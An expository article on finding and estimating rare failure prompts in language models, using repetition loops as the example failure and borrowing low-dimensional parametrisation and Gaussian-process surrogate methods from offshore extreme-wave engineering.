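# Searching for rare failure prompts in language models by reducing prompts to a few parameters

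## Why random testing misses rare failures

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, such as words, parts of words or punctuation marks, from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. After a user sends a prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next, picks one, appends it, and repeats the process with the longer text. The response ends when the model picks a special end token or reaches the operator's length limit.

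Developers test a model before release largely by running it on many prompts and checking the responses. This finds common failures quickly. But some failures happen on so few prompts that a test of practical size will probably miss them, even though they can occur every day in a service with a billion users.

### Endless output

Endless output is a convenient failure to study because it is harmless and easy to measure. The model repeats itself until it hits the length limit. In the simplest form, which *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) calls a tight loop, it writes the same short phrase over and over.

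How often a model gets stuck in a repetition loop depends heavily on the prompt. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) ran several small open models under default settings. Qwen3-4B looped in 0% of its responses to prose prompts and 21% of its responses to prompts for structured output such as JSON. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. Someone who tested Qwen3-4B on prose alone would have seen almost no looping.

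A model's response also depends on decoding, the rule for picking the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt always gives the same response. Random decoding draws the next token according to the model's probabilities, often after discarding unlikely tokens. A common version, top-p, keeps just enough of the most probable tokens for their probabilities to add up to a threshold such as 0.9.

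Loops persist because each repetition raises the probability of the next one. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes how greedy decoding keeps picking the repeated tokens, which are already the most probable, until the length limit stops the output. Random decoding can escape a loop by picking a different token, but top-p at 0.9 discards every alternative at any position where the repeating token has a probability of 0.9 or more. Chen and Wang fed models up to 200 copies of a passage and found that, under top-p at 0.9, 71% to 100% of the passages allowed no escape during the last ten repetitions. When no tokens were discarded, every passage allowed an escape.

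### Severity, threshold and failure probability

A prompt x is a sequence of L tokens from a vocabulary of K tokens. Its severity s(x) is a number that measures how bad the model's response is. For endless output, the obvious measure is the length of the response in tokens. A prompt fails when its severity reaches a threshold τ. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) sets τ at 20,000 tokens for most of its tests.

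They also tried a second severity measure, which scores how much of the response consists of repeated runs of two, three and four tokens. Scores range from 0 to 1, and they set the threshold at 0.99. The estimated failure rate depended heavily on the measure. On the same set of random prompts, they estimated that Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning reached the length threshold for about 0.13% of prompts and the repetition threshold for about 5.7%.

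The failure probability p is the chance that a prompt drawn from a stated distribution D fails:

p = P[ s(X) ≥ τ ], with X drawn from D.

The distribution might be last month's user traffic, random strings of tokens, or the output of a prompt generator. Without a specified distribution, p has no meaning. Eshra and colleagues tested another Nvidia model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, with two recipes for generating random prompts. With one recipe, 54.5% of prompts led to over-long output, compared with 0.93% with the other. Both figures are correct for their own distributions, but Eshra and colleagues warn that neither measures how often real users will see the failure.

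### Too many prompts to list

A vocabulary of K tokens allows K^L different prompts of L tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a prompt of 40 tokens (a sentence or two), there are 50,000^40, or about 10^188, possible prompts.

Nobody could test every prompt on such a list. OpenAI (2025) reported that people send ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, and a century of testing at that rate would cover about 10^14 prompts. Most of the 10^188 sequences are nonsense, but even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, 10^40 prompts would remain.

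Direct sampling, also called simple Monte Carlo, avoids running the whole list. The tester draws N prompts independently from the distribution, runs them and counts the failures. The accuracy depends on N and p, not on K^L, much as a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The difficulty with direct sampling therefore comes only from p being small.

### What direct sampling costs

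If each randomly sampled prompt has probability p of causing a failure, the expected number of failures among N prompts is Np. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) for small p. This probability falls to 5% when Np is about 3, so a tester needs about 3/p prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

Measuring the failure rate p takes more prompts. The estimate is the number of failures divided by N. Its relative standard error, meaning its typical error as a fraction of p, is √((1 − p)/(Np)), or roughly 1/√(Np) when p is small. Eshra and colleagues accept a direct estimate if at least 20 of the first 200 prompts fail. With exactly 20 failures, the relative standard error is about 0.21. Reducing it to 0.1 takes about 100 failures, or about 100/p prompts.

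| Failure probability p | Prompts for a 95% chance of one failure | Prompts for a relative standard error of 0.1 | Failures per day at 2.5 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-2 | 300 | 10,000 | 25 million |
| 10^-4 | 30,000 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 1 billion | 250 |

When the failure probability p is 10^-2, direct sampling needs few prompts, and there is little reason to use another method. In 16 of the 40 cases that Eshra and colleagues ran on open models, the first 200 prompts were enough, and one model, Phi-4-reasoning, produced over-long output on all 200. At p = 10^-4, a test of 10,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing no failure. Eshra and colleagues estimated a rate near this for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, where about 3.4 prompts in 10,000 reached 20,000 tokens. A tester would need about 9,000 prompts to be fairly sure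 of finding one. At p = 10^-7, a test of 10,000 prompts has only a 0.1% chance of containing a failure.

Even developers who can test on real traffic can miss failures that are too rare for their sample. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI replays past conversations by removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write it again. They also checked a sample of about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's traffic after release for new kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed that this audit would catch any kind that occurred at least ten times. A kind of misbehaviour needs an expected count of about 20 to have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. That is a rate of 2.86 in 100,000, and the audit could miss anything rarer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*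 (2026) puts the limit of the replay method at one in 200,000 messages, and gives the example of a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. A run of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing it.

The last column of the table shows why rare failures matter. A failure with p = 10^-7 would most likely never appear in a test of a million prompts, but a service answering 2.5 billion prompts a day would produce it about 250 times a day. The 2.5 billion figure dates from July 2025, when OpenAI counted over half a billion users. CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* reports that the number of users has since passed one billion, so today's traffic is probably larger.

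If N test prompts produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/N. A test of one million prompts with no failures still allows a failure probability of up to about 3 × 10^-6, or 7,500 failures a day. To lower that bound to about one failure a day, the tester would need to run 7.5 billion prompts without a failure, which is three days of the service's traffic. These figures assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the traffic.

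That assumption is unreliable when failures cluster in one unusual kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) studied this situation in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. Their experiments included a failure-prone kind of input that was usually missing from the small evaluation set but appeared about three times on average in the much larger deployment set. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* addresses the same mismatch in scale and tries to extrapolate from the worst results in a small test.

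### Finding, estimating and ruling out

A tester might want to find a prompt that fails, estimate how often prompts fail, or confirm that no prompt fails. These goals require different evidence.

Anyone can verify a failing prompt by running it, so a search for failures can use any method that works, including going straight to the strangest prompts available. Engineers who validate aircraft and self-driving cars call this search falsification, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) treats it separately from estimating the failure probability p. If a search finds fifty failing prompts by concentrating on a promising region of the prompt space, the searcher can't use that count to estimate p without knowing how likely a randomly drawn prompt was to fall in that region.

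Estimating p is sometimes possible even when finding a failing prompt is not. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. No one can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but treating the output as random gives that string a probability of about 1 in 2^256. This example is artificial. For endless output, estimating p usually also turns up failing prompts, because the estimate is built from samples. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) makes this point about black-box systems in general.

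Sampling cannot show that no failing prompt exists. Suppose all 10^188 prompts were equally likely and 10^100 of them failed. The failure probability would be 10^-88, which no feasible test could distinguish from zero. Ruling out failures requires a proof about the system, which normally requires access to its internals. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, therefore covers formal methods separately from sampling techniques. An operator can guarantee that no output is endless by setting a length limit, but a response that would otherwise have continued forever is still useless to the user.

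### Rare prompts and rare responses

A failure can be rare because very few prompts cause it, even if those prompts cause it every time, or because an ordinary prompt causes it only occasionally when the model samples its output at random. If q(x) is the fraction of runs on which prompt x fails, the overall failure probability is the average of q(x) over the distribution of prompts. An overall rate of 10^-4 could mean that one prompt in 10,000 always fails, that every prompt fails once in 10,000 runs, or some mixture of these.

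Running a failing prompt again will usually show whether the response or the prompt was unlucky. A user who gets an unlucky response can press "regenerate" and will almost certainly be fine, but a user with an unlucky prompt will get the same failure again.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, study unlucky responses. They hold the prompt fixed and ask, for instance, how often a small model trained on children's stories writes a continuation that is very hard to read. Searching through prompts would not answer that question. The rest of this discussion is about the separate problem of unlucky prompts. Greedy decoding isolates this problem because it gives each prompt only one response, with one severity. This makes q(x) either 0 or 1, so all the randomness lies in which prompt comes up. ARC's experiments use greedy decoding for single-token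 outputs. Eshra and colleagues use it for all their open models, but their figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 come from the providers' default random decoding and so reflect both unlucky prompts and unlucky responses.

Results on endless output under greedy decoding probably carry over in part to commercial services, most of which decode randomly. With random decoding, whether a loop starts depends partly on chance, but Chen and Wang's results suggest that an established loop can be as hard to leave under top-p as under greedy decoding.

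### Searching fewer dimensions

With greedy decoding, each prompt has a fixed severity, but there are roughly 10^188 prompts, and the ones that fail may be too rare for direct sampling to find. Ocean engineers have faced a similar problem with random waves, since only a few of the countless possible sequences are dangerous to a ship. They described each wave input with a few numbers and searched over those numbers.

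The same could be tried with prompts. A parametrisation assigns each prompt d numbers, where d is far smaller than the number of choices that went into the prompt. One number might be the prompt's length and another the share of its tokens that repeat. Three such numbers with ten settings each make 1,000 combinations, which a tester could try in an afternoon. Whether those tests would find the rare failures depends on how well the three numbers predict severity. One prompt may set off a loop while another with the same length and share of repeated tokens gets a normal answer.

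## How wave inputs were reduced to a few parameters

An offshore wind turbine has to survive the worst waves of several decades. Engineers estimate the height of those waves by feeding a random wave record into one edge of a simulated stretch of sea and computing how the waves travel, steepen and merge on their way to the turbine. The wave record corresponds to the prompt given to a language model. The record's severity is the height of the largest crest that reaches the turbine during the run, and the record counts as a failure if that height reaches a threshold τ.

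### Simulating an irregular sea

An irregular sea is approximately a sum of many regular waves with different frequencies. At the edge of the simulated area, the height η of the surface at time t is

η(t) = Σ √(S(f_j) Δf) · [A_j cos(2πf_j t) + B_j sin(2πf_j t)],

where the sum runs over frequencies f_j spaced Δf apart. S is the wave spectrum, a curve that gives the energy of the sea at each frequency. Two numbers largely fix its shape: the significant wave height, which is roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves, and the peak period, which is the period of the most energetic waves. The coefficients A_j and B_j are random. The engineer draws each one independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and every new set of draws gives a different record of the same sea state.

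Longer records need more coefficients because the frequency spacing, Δf, is one divided by the duration. Between 0.05 and 0.3 hertz, a ten-minute record has 151 frequencies and therefore 302 coefficients, while a one-hour record has 901 frequencies and 1,802 coefficients.

Direct sampling needs as many runs for wave inputs as it does for prompts. In *Low-dimensional offshore wave input for extreme event quantification*, Šehić, Bredmose and colleagues (2020) wanted to estimate a failure probability of 2 in 1,000 with a relative error of 0.1. This takes 50,000 runs by direct sampling, or 35 days of computing at one minute per run. The most detailed models need hours per run.

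### Too many dimensions for a surrogate

Engineers often reduce the number of runs by fitting a surrogate, a fast statistical model that predicts severity from the input. They run the real model a few hundred times, fit the surrogate to the results, and use it to predict the severity of all the other inputs.

The number of runs needed to fit a surrogate grows quickly with the number of inputs. A quadratic surface in d inputs has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients and needs at least that many runs. That is 66 runs for 10 inputs, 46,056 for 302 inputs (almost as many as direct sampling takes), and about 1.6 million for 1,802 inputs.

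More flexible surrogates predict an input's severity from nearby runs, but in 1,802 dimensions no two runs are close together. The distance between two random sets of 1,802 normal coefficients is about 60 and almost always falls between 57 and 63. Every earlier run is therefore about equally far from the new input, and none is much more useful than the rest for predicting its severity.

### Two numbers for a wave group

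Large waves at sea tend to travel in groups. Under some conditions a group focuses, meaning its energy gathers into one or two much higher waves. Cousins and Sapsis (2015), in *Reduced order prediction of rare events in unidirectional nonlinear water waves*, showed that energy concentrated over a critical length triggers this focusing. By tracking only this energy in simulated seas, they could predict 25 wave periods in advance where an intense wave would appear.

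This suggested that an engineer could describe the dangerous part of a wave record by the height and length of a group and ignore the other details. Mohamad and Sapsis (2018), in *A sequential sampling strategy for extreme event statistics in nonlinear dynamical systems*, did this for an offshore platform. They gave every group the same bell-like shape, A · sech(x/L), where A is its height, L its length and x the position along the group. A and L therefore determine the whole wave input. This kind of parametrisation, which builds an input from chosen numbers, is called a generator map.

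To turn results for particular wave groups into a failure probability, they also needed to know how often each combination of A and L occurs. They simulated many random seas from the wave spectrum, which takes little computation when there is no structure in the water, and measured A and L for the groups in them. This measurement requires a descriptor map, a parametrisation that computes the parameters from an existing input.

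In *Full Resolution of Extreme Ship Response Statistics*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain one way to build such a map. They draw an envelope, a smooth curve over the tops of the waves, and fit a bell curve to each bulge in it. The height and width of the bell curve are the group's A and L. Their first fitting method, adapted from software that detects features in images, made the groups too short. An extra fitting step raised the average similarity between fitted and actual groups from 0.78 to 0.91. The method only suits narrow-band seas, where most of the energy lies near one frequency and the surface looks like a series of separate groups.

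Mohamad and Sapsis estimated the distribution of the largest force on the platform from 10 to 20 carefully chosen runs of a model with millions of variables. Their estimate agreed well with what they call the exact distribution, which came from interpolating between 48 runs of the same idealised wave groups. This shows that 10 to 20 runs can replace 48 within the two-parameter description, but not how well idealised wave groups represent a real irregular sea.

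### Ten statistics for a wave record

Šehić and colleagues doubted that a single wave group would be informative enough when the waves travel a long way before reaching the structure. They instead described the whole wave record at the edge of the simulated area with ten standard statistics, and divided each statistic by its largest value.

| Statistic | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Maximum crest | The highest point of the record |
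| Variance | The average squared distance from the mean level |
| Skewness | Whether high crests outweigh deep troughs |
| Kurtosis | How much of the variation comes from rare, large excursions |
| Root mean square | The typical size of the elevation, ignoring its sign |
| Approximate entropy | How irregular and unpredictable the record is |
| 50th percentile | The level that the surface stays below half the time |
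| 75th percentile | The level that it stays below three-quarters of the time |
| 90th percentile | The level that it stays below nine-tenths of the time |
| Mode | The most frequent elevation |

The ten statistics measure fewer than ten separate properties. If the mean level is zero, the root mean square is the square root of the variance. Šehić and colleagues also found that both correlate strongly with the two upper percentiles.

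These statistics form only a descriptor map. Many different wave records share the same variance, skewness and other values, so a record can't be rebuilt from them. Šehić and colleagues therefore generated a pool of 50,000 records, computed the ten statistics for each, and then decided which records to run through the wave model.

### Gaussian processes

Their surrogate was a Gaussian process, which predicts a severity for every parameter setting and also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. It rests on the assumption that similar settings lead to similar severities. A function called the kernel determines how quickly the similarity fades with distance. In a common version, the correlation between the severities at settings z and z′ is

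r = exp(−|z − z′|² / 2λ),

where λ controls how far the influence of a run reaches.

Suppose the largest crest is typically 6 m high, with a standard deviation of 1.5 m, and one run has produced a crest of 9 m. At a nearby setting with r = 0.8, the prediction is 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 8.4 m, and the uncertainty is 1.5 × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.9 m. At a distant setting with r = 0.1, the prediction is 6.3 m and the uncertainty is 1.49 m, nearly the same as without the run. At the run's own setting, the prediction is exactly 9 m and the uncertainty is zero.

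With many runs, the same calculation weighs all of them together. It involves inverting a matrix with one row and one column per run, so the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs, which is manageable for a few hundred.

Šehić and colleagues gave each of the ten statistics its own λ, because severity may change quickly with one statistic and slowly with another. They also added an overall linear or quadratic trend. The software fits these settings to make the observed runs as probable as possible, so the uncertainty is also an estimate. If the first runs include only ordinary waves, the fitted surface may be too smooth and the uncertainty too small.

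### Choosing which waves to run

To estimate a failure probability, the surrogate only has to put each record on the correct side of the threshold τ. A record with a predicted crest far below τ and a small uncertainty is not worth running. Šehić and colleagues therefore ranked the records by

U = |μ − τ| / σ,

where μ is the predicted severity and σ its uncertainty. The records with the smallest U are the ones that the surrogate is most likely to misclassify. If the Gaussian process is right about its uncertainty, the chance of misclassification is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −U.

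Suppose the threshold τ in the example above is 9.45 m. The nearby setting has U = |8.4 − 9.45| / 0.9 = 1.17, so its chance of misclassification is 12%. The distant setting has U = 2.11 and a chance of about 2%. The nearby setting should be run first even though its prediction is less uncertain, because it is much closer to the threshold.

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Generate 50,000 wave records and compute the ten statistics of each.
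2. Pick 60 records and run the wave model on them.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to the results and predict the severity of all 50,000 records, with uncertainties.
4. Estimate the failure probability as the share of records with μ ≥ τ. Repeat the count with the upper limits μ + 1.96σ and the lower limits μ − 1.96σ.
5. Divide the difference between the upper and lower estimates by the main estimate. Stop if this error measure is 2 or less.
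6. Otherwise run the wave model on the records with the smallest U, add the results to the training data, and return to step 3.

The stopping rule is lenient. With an error measure of 2 and an estimated failure probability of 10^-3, the upper and lower estimates still differ by 2 × 10^-3.

Other selection rules cover the whole tail of the distribution instead of one threshold. Mohamad and Sapsis choose the run expected to most reduce the gap between the upper and lower estimates of the probability curve, measured on a logarithmic scale so that rare outcomes count. Gong and colleagues note that rare outcomes can also be unusually small, so they weight the gap by the sixth power of the response to emphasize large responses.

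### A test with a known answer

Šehić and colleagues first tested the procedure on a version of the Korteweg–de Vries equation, a simple description of waves in shallow water. The model is fast enough to run 50,000 times in a day, so they could compare the surrogate with direct sampling. Each run covered ten minutes of a storm in water 20 m deep, with a significant wave height of 6.8 m.

The surrogate was poor after the first 60 runs. It differed clearly from direct sampling for crests with a probability below about 1 in 100, and the error measure was 10.96. The table gives the results after the procedure stopped. The crest height at 10^-3 is the height that the largest crest exceeds in one run out of 1,000.

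| Method | Runs of the wave model | Crest height at 10^-3 | Crest height at 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 50,000 | 9.48 m | 10.48 m |
| Surrogate with quadratic trend | 434 | 9.38 m | 10.48 m |
| Surrogate with linear trend | 400 | 9.22 m | 10.42 m |

With the quadratic trend, the estimate at 10^-3 was within 10 cm of direct sampling, using fewer than 1% of the runs. The exact match at 10^-4 is limited evidence of accuracy because only about five of the 50,000 runs exceed a level with that probability, which makes the direct-sampling figure itself uncertain.

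The surrogate probably didn't need to predict crest heights very accurately to do this well. About 50 of the 50,000 records exceed the 10^-3 level, and the procedure ran the wave model on more than 370 records it had picked as close calls. The Gaussian process reproduces the true result for any record the wave model has run, so the ten statistics only had to be accurate enough for the procedure to include most of the dangerous records in that group. For more common waves, where the procedure ran fewer records, the surrogate's estimates differed noticeably from direct sampling.

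The threshold also helped. Šehić and colleagues set it at 9.45 m, almost exactly the 10^-3 level from direct sampling. An engineer with a slow model would not know that level in advance.

The error measure already seemed unreliable in this test. It ended at 1 for the linear trend and 1.66 for the quadratic trend, although the quadratic trend was closer to direct sampling at both levels.

### A test without a known answer

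The second test used OceanWave3D, a more realistic and much slower model. The waves travelled up a sloping seabed, from water 50 m deep to water 15 m deep, and Šehić and colleagues recorded the crests where the water was about 30 m deep. The significant wave height was 4 m and each run covered 256 seconds. The model was too slow to run 50,000 times, so there is no direct-sampling result to compare with the surrogate's.

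They set τ at 4 m and began with 60 random records. The error measure was 5.4, which seemed fairly close to the stopping value of 2, but it then rose. After 615 runs it was 95.7, its lowest value since the learning had begun. By then the estimates suggested that the 10^-3 level was above 4 m, so they raised τ to 4.6 m and ran another 230 records. The table shows the error measure and the predicted crest heights at three thresholds.

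| Runs | Error measure at 3.45 m | Error measure at 4 m | Error measure at 4.6 m | Crest height at 10^-3 | Crest height at 10^-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 2 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 6.54 m | 10.06 m |
| 615 | 23.9 | 95.7 | 32.4 | 4.69 m | 5.41 m |
| 845 | 30 | 0.1 | 0 | 4.93 m | 5.80 m |

After 60 runs, the predicted crest at 10^-3 was a third higher than the final estimate, but the error measure looked almost acceptable. After 615 runs, the prediction was much closer, but the error measure was nearly 18 times as large. If Šehić and colleagues had chosen a threshold of 3.45 m, the first error measure would have been 2, and the procedure would have stopped after 60 runs with a badly wrong estimate of the tail.

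A likely explanation is that the first 60 records contained almost no extreme waves. The Gaussian process extended the pattern of ordinary waves into the tail and calculated its uncertainty as if that pattern held there. When runs from the tail didn't fit the pattern, the new fit had to allow for much more variation, and the uncertainty grew. A surrogate's uncertainty is calculated on the assumption that its model is right, so it is a poor indicator of when the model is wrong, and Šehić and colleagues advise scepticism about it.

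The same caution applies to the final error measures of 0.1 and 0, because they show only that the upper and lower estimates agree. The other evidence for the final result is that the curve looks like the one from the Korteweg–de Vries test. Running extra randomly chosen records would be an independent but weak check. Even after 1,000 runs without a failure, the failure probability could still be as high as about 3 × 10^-3, three times the level Šehić and colleagues were interested in.

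The 845 runs are 1.7% of the 50,000 that direct sampling would have taken. Only the Korteweg–de Vries test shows that a reduction as large as the one reported can come with an accurate answer.

### Choosing the parameters

Šehić and colleagues chose the ten statistics by judgement, and it was hard to tell beforehand which ones would matter. In the Korteweg–de Vries test, the mode correlated most strongly with the largest crest at the structure. Skewness, which offshore engineers usually consider important, hardly correlated with it, and the correlation for the 50th percentile was practically zero.

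In OceanWave3D, the most useful statistics changed with water depth. Over the flat part of the seabed, the maximum crest, kurtosis and approximate entropy of the input had the most influence. As the water became shallower, the variance, root mean square and upper percentiles became the most influential. Keeping only the three best statistics for deep water would have dropped the ones that mattered closer to shore. The correlations behind these rankings are rough because the U rule had picked most of the 845 runs. The shift is still plausible, since shallow water changes the shape of waves.

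The alternative is to find the parameters from the response of the model. In a separate paper, Šehić, Bredmose and colleagues (2021), in *Active-Subspace Analysis of Exceedance Probability for Shallow-Water Waves*, tried this on the same Korteweg–de Vries model. For each of 544 random records, they computed the gradient of the largest crest height, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the 302 coefficients. They then looked for the combinations of coefficients, or directions, along which the crest height changes most. These are the leading eigenvectors of the matrix

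C = E[∇s ∇sᵀ],

where ∇s is the gradient of severity and E is the average over random records. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. The directions with the largest eigenvalues span the active subspace, and a record's coordinates in it become the parameters of the surrogate.

The eigenvalues fell gradually, without the sharp drop after the first few that would have shown how many directions to keep. Using an error bound gave 17 directions, while keeping 90% of the total variation would have required 58. With 17 directions, the surrogate gave a crest height of 9.45 m at the 10^-3 probability level, the same as direct sampling. At 10^-4 it gave 10.65 m, while direct sampling gave 10.5 m.

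The strongest direction was a focused wave group. The calculation's only information about groups came from the gradients, so this result supports Cousins, Mohamad and Sapsis's choice of wave groups, which they based on physics.

Active subspaces still have two drawbacks. The first is that the gradients can take many runs to compute. Šehić and colleagues count 544 evaluations, about 1% of the number direct sampling needs, but their way of computing a gradient takes about one run per coefficient. Counting those runs brings the total to around 164,000, more than three times as many as direct sampling needs. An adjoint solver can compute a whole gradient in roughly the time of one run, but they didn't use one. The second drawback is that the eigenvalues are averages over all records, so a direction that matters only in a few rare records can rank low, even if those are the records that fail.

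### Wave-group methods since 2025

*Efficient Estimation of Temporal Exceeding Probability for Ship Responses* (Hafezi, Gong and Pan, 2025) extends two-parameter wave groups beyond narrow-band seas. Hafezi and colleagues define a group as a run of consecutive waves that all exceed a chosen height, and record only its length and its highest wave. Earlier work by Guth and Sapsis needed 20 to 30 parameters for such seas. Hafezi and colleagues estimated the fraction of time that a ship rolls beyond a given angle, and checked their estimates against long direct simulations in 36 cases. After 210 runs, the average error was about 15% or less in most cases and reached 20% in the hardest ones. In one typical case, their method needed about 12,500 seconds of simulated sea, compared with 29 million for direct simulation.

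This is better evidence than the platform study's, because the reference did not depend on wave groups. However, Hafezi and colleagues modeled the ship with a single equation for rolling to make the long reference simulations feasible. They also had to treat differences in roll between wave groups of the same length and height as random noise, because such groups can differ in shape.

*Towards a Statistical Validation of the Critical Wave Groups Method* (Silva and Maki, 2025) tests a related method on a more detailed simulation of a ship that steers itself and moves freely in all directions. For a wave group with a given number of waves and a given period, Silva and Maki raise the height until the ship just reaches the roll angle of interest. They calculate how often the sea produces a group at least that high. The results agreed well with 1,000 hours of random waves. The test covered one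 speed, one heading and one sea state, and Silva and Maki describe it as a first step towards validation.

Violent impacts, such as waves slamming into a hull or breaking over a deck, are a harder problem. van Essen and Seyffert (2025), in *Design loads for wave impacts*, note that nobody had tested sampling methods based on Gaussian processes on such strongly non-linear loads. They also discuss screening methods, which use a quantity that is quick to compute to pick out wave events for detailed simulation. Engineers choose this quantity from experience, and a poor choice makes the estimated extremes too low, because it can select the second or third worst event and leave out the worst. Their method estimates the statistical relation between this quantity and the load, instead of assuming that events rank in the same order on both. In their tests, its estimates of the most probable maximum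 load were within 2% to 15% of those from direct sampling, and it used 1% to 3% of the detailed simulation time.

The two-parameter description is still in use. In *Variational Goal-Oriented Optimal Experimental Design for Mixed-Distribution Quantities of Interest*, Cheng, Huan and Pan (2026) use the length and height of a wave group to decide which waves to generate in an experiment on ship roll.

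### What the wave problem supplies

Reducing a wave record to a few numbers works as well as it does partly because the distribution of inputs is known. Once an engineer fixes the spectrum, the random coefficients follow a normal distribution, so a failure probability has a definite meaning for that sea state. Engineers can also simulate seas to find how often each combination of parameters occurs.

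The physics of water waves is also well understood, so Cousins and Sapsis had a reason to look at the length of a wave group before anyone had fitted a surrogate. Even the ten statistics that Šehić and colleagues picked by judgement describe properties that plausibly affect crest height.

The response is also graded, so it shows how close a record came to the threshold. A Gaussian process can use a crest of 4.4 m to find worse records, even if the threshold is 4.6 m. Hafezi and colleagues lost this information when they measured the time a ship spends beyond a given roll angle, because that time is exactly zero for most wave groups, whether the ship barely moved or nearly reached the angle. They restored it by replacing the zeros with negative numbers that measure how far the largest roll fell short.

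Finally, generating a wave record from a formula and random numbers takes very little computation, and computing its statistics takes little more. Šehić and colleagues could therefore examine 50,000 records and run the full OceanWave3D simulation for only 845.

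## What it means to parametrise prompts, and why it might help

A tester could parametrise prompts with either a descriptor map or a generator map, the two kinds of parametrisation from the wave studies. The choice affects which failures a search can find and which failure probability it estimates.

### Descriptor maps and generator maps

A descriptor map φ takes an input x and returns d numbers, φ(x) = (z₁, …, z_d). The ten statistics that Šehić and colleagues computed from each wave record are a descriptor map with d = 10. A simple descriptor map for prompts, with d = 2, would return the number of tokens and the share of them that had appeared earlier in the prompt. If every word is one token, "the cat saw the cat" and "a dog bit a dog" both have the description (5, 0.4). At a length of 40 tokens, the share of repeated tokens can take only 40 values. There are about 10^188 prompts of that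 length, so each description fits more than 10^186 of them on average.

A generator map h works in the other direction, taking d numbers z and returning an input x = h(z). Mohamad and Sapsis used one with d = 2 to turn a height and a length into the bell-shaped wave group. RARETRAP, a method for prompts by Eshra and colleagues, uses one with d = 200 to produce 40 tokens.

A tester who has only a descriptor map can choose among existing prompts but can't make new ones, just as Šehić and colleagues could only choose from their pool of 50,000 wave records. A pool of that size would contain about 100 failures if the failure probability were 2 in 1,000, but at a probability of 10^-7 it would have only a 0.5% chance of containing any.

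A bigger pool helps, since collecting and describing prompts takes far fewer resources than running them. At p = 10^-7, a pool of 30 million prompts has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure. But a tester who can run only 3,000 of them needs a description good enough to rank that failure among the most suspicious 0.01% of the pool.

A generator map has no pool to run out of, but it brings its own distribution. If the tester draws the parameters Z at random, the search estimates

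p_h = P[ s(h(Z)) ≥ τ ],

which can be very different from the failure probability on user traffic. It also depends on d. In one of Eshra and colleagues' set-ups, increasing d from 100 to 400 raised the estimated share of prompts that led Qwen3-14B to over-long output from about 0.08% to 0.55%.

For wave groups, engineers avoided this problem by using the same two numbers in both kinds of map. To do the same for prompts, a tester would need parameters that can be used to generate prompts and can also be measured in the prompts that users write.

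### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, the token's embedding. If each embedding has 4,096 numbers, a 40-token prompt becomes 40 × 4,096 = 163,840 numbers. This total is one of four quantities people might call the size or dimension of a prompt.

| Quantity | Ten-minute wave record | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the input | 600 seconds | 40 tokens |
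| Numbers in the full representation | 302 coefficients | 163,840 embedding values |
| Parameters d | 10 statistics | 200 in RARETRAP |
| Directions that change severity | 17 or 58, depending on the criterion | Unknown |

The embedding count greatly overstates the variety of prompts. Each position can hold only one of K embeddings, so with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about 624 bits are enough to identify any 40-token prompt, and these fit in ten 64-bit numbers.

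The tester chooses d, but the number of directions that change severity depends on the language model. If d is too small, the search can miss some of these directions, and if it is too large, the search uses runs on directions that don't affect severity.

### The argument for compression

The case for searching over parameters instead of prompts rests on four premises:

1. Severity depends almost entirely on the d parameters.
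2. Severity changes gradually enough with the parameters for past tests to predict new ones.
3. The tester can turn every relevant parameter setting into a prompt.
4. The tester knows how often each parameter setting occurs.

If the first three premises hold, severity is in effect a function of d numbers. The number of tests needed to find failures then depends on d and on how quickly severity changes, but not on the length of the prompt. The fourth matters only for estimating a failure probability.

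A small d is not enough without premise 2. Suppose someone numbers all 10^188 prompts in random order. The number alone determines the prompt, so d = 1, and premises 1 and 3 hold perfectly. But the severity of prompt 7 gives no information about that of prompt 8, so the search is as hard as before.

### How well the premises fit text

Chen and Wang's results give premise 1 some support, because a single yes-or-no feature, whether the prompt asked for structured output, made a large difference to how often Qwen3-4B looped. But that feature can't explain why 79% of the responses to structured prompts did not loop. The main reason to doubt the premise is that one word can change what a prompt asks for. "List the first ten prime numbers" and "List all of the prime numbers" both have six words and no repeats, so the two-number descriptor treats them as identical, even though only the first has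 a natural end. Such hidden variation is a smaller problem for waves, because a slight change to one coefficient shifts the water surface only slightly.

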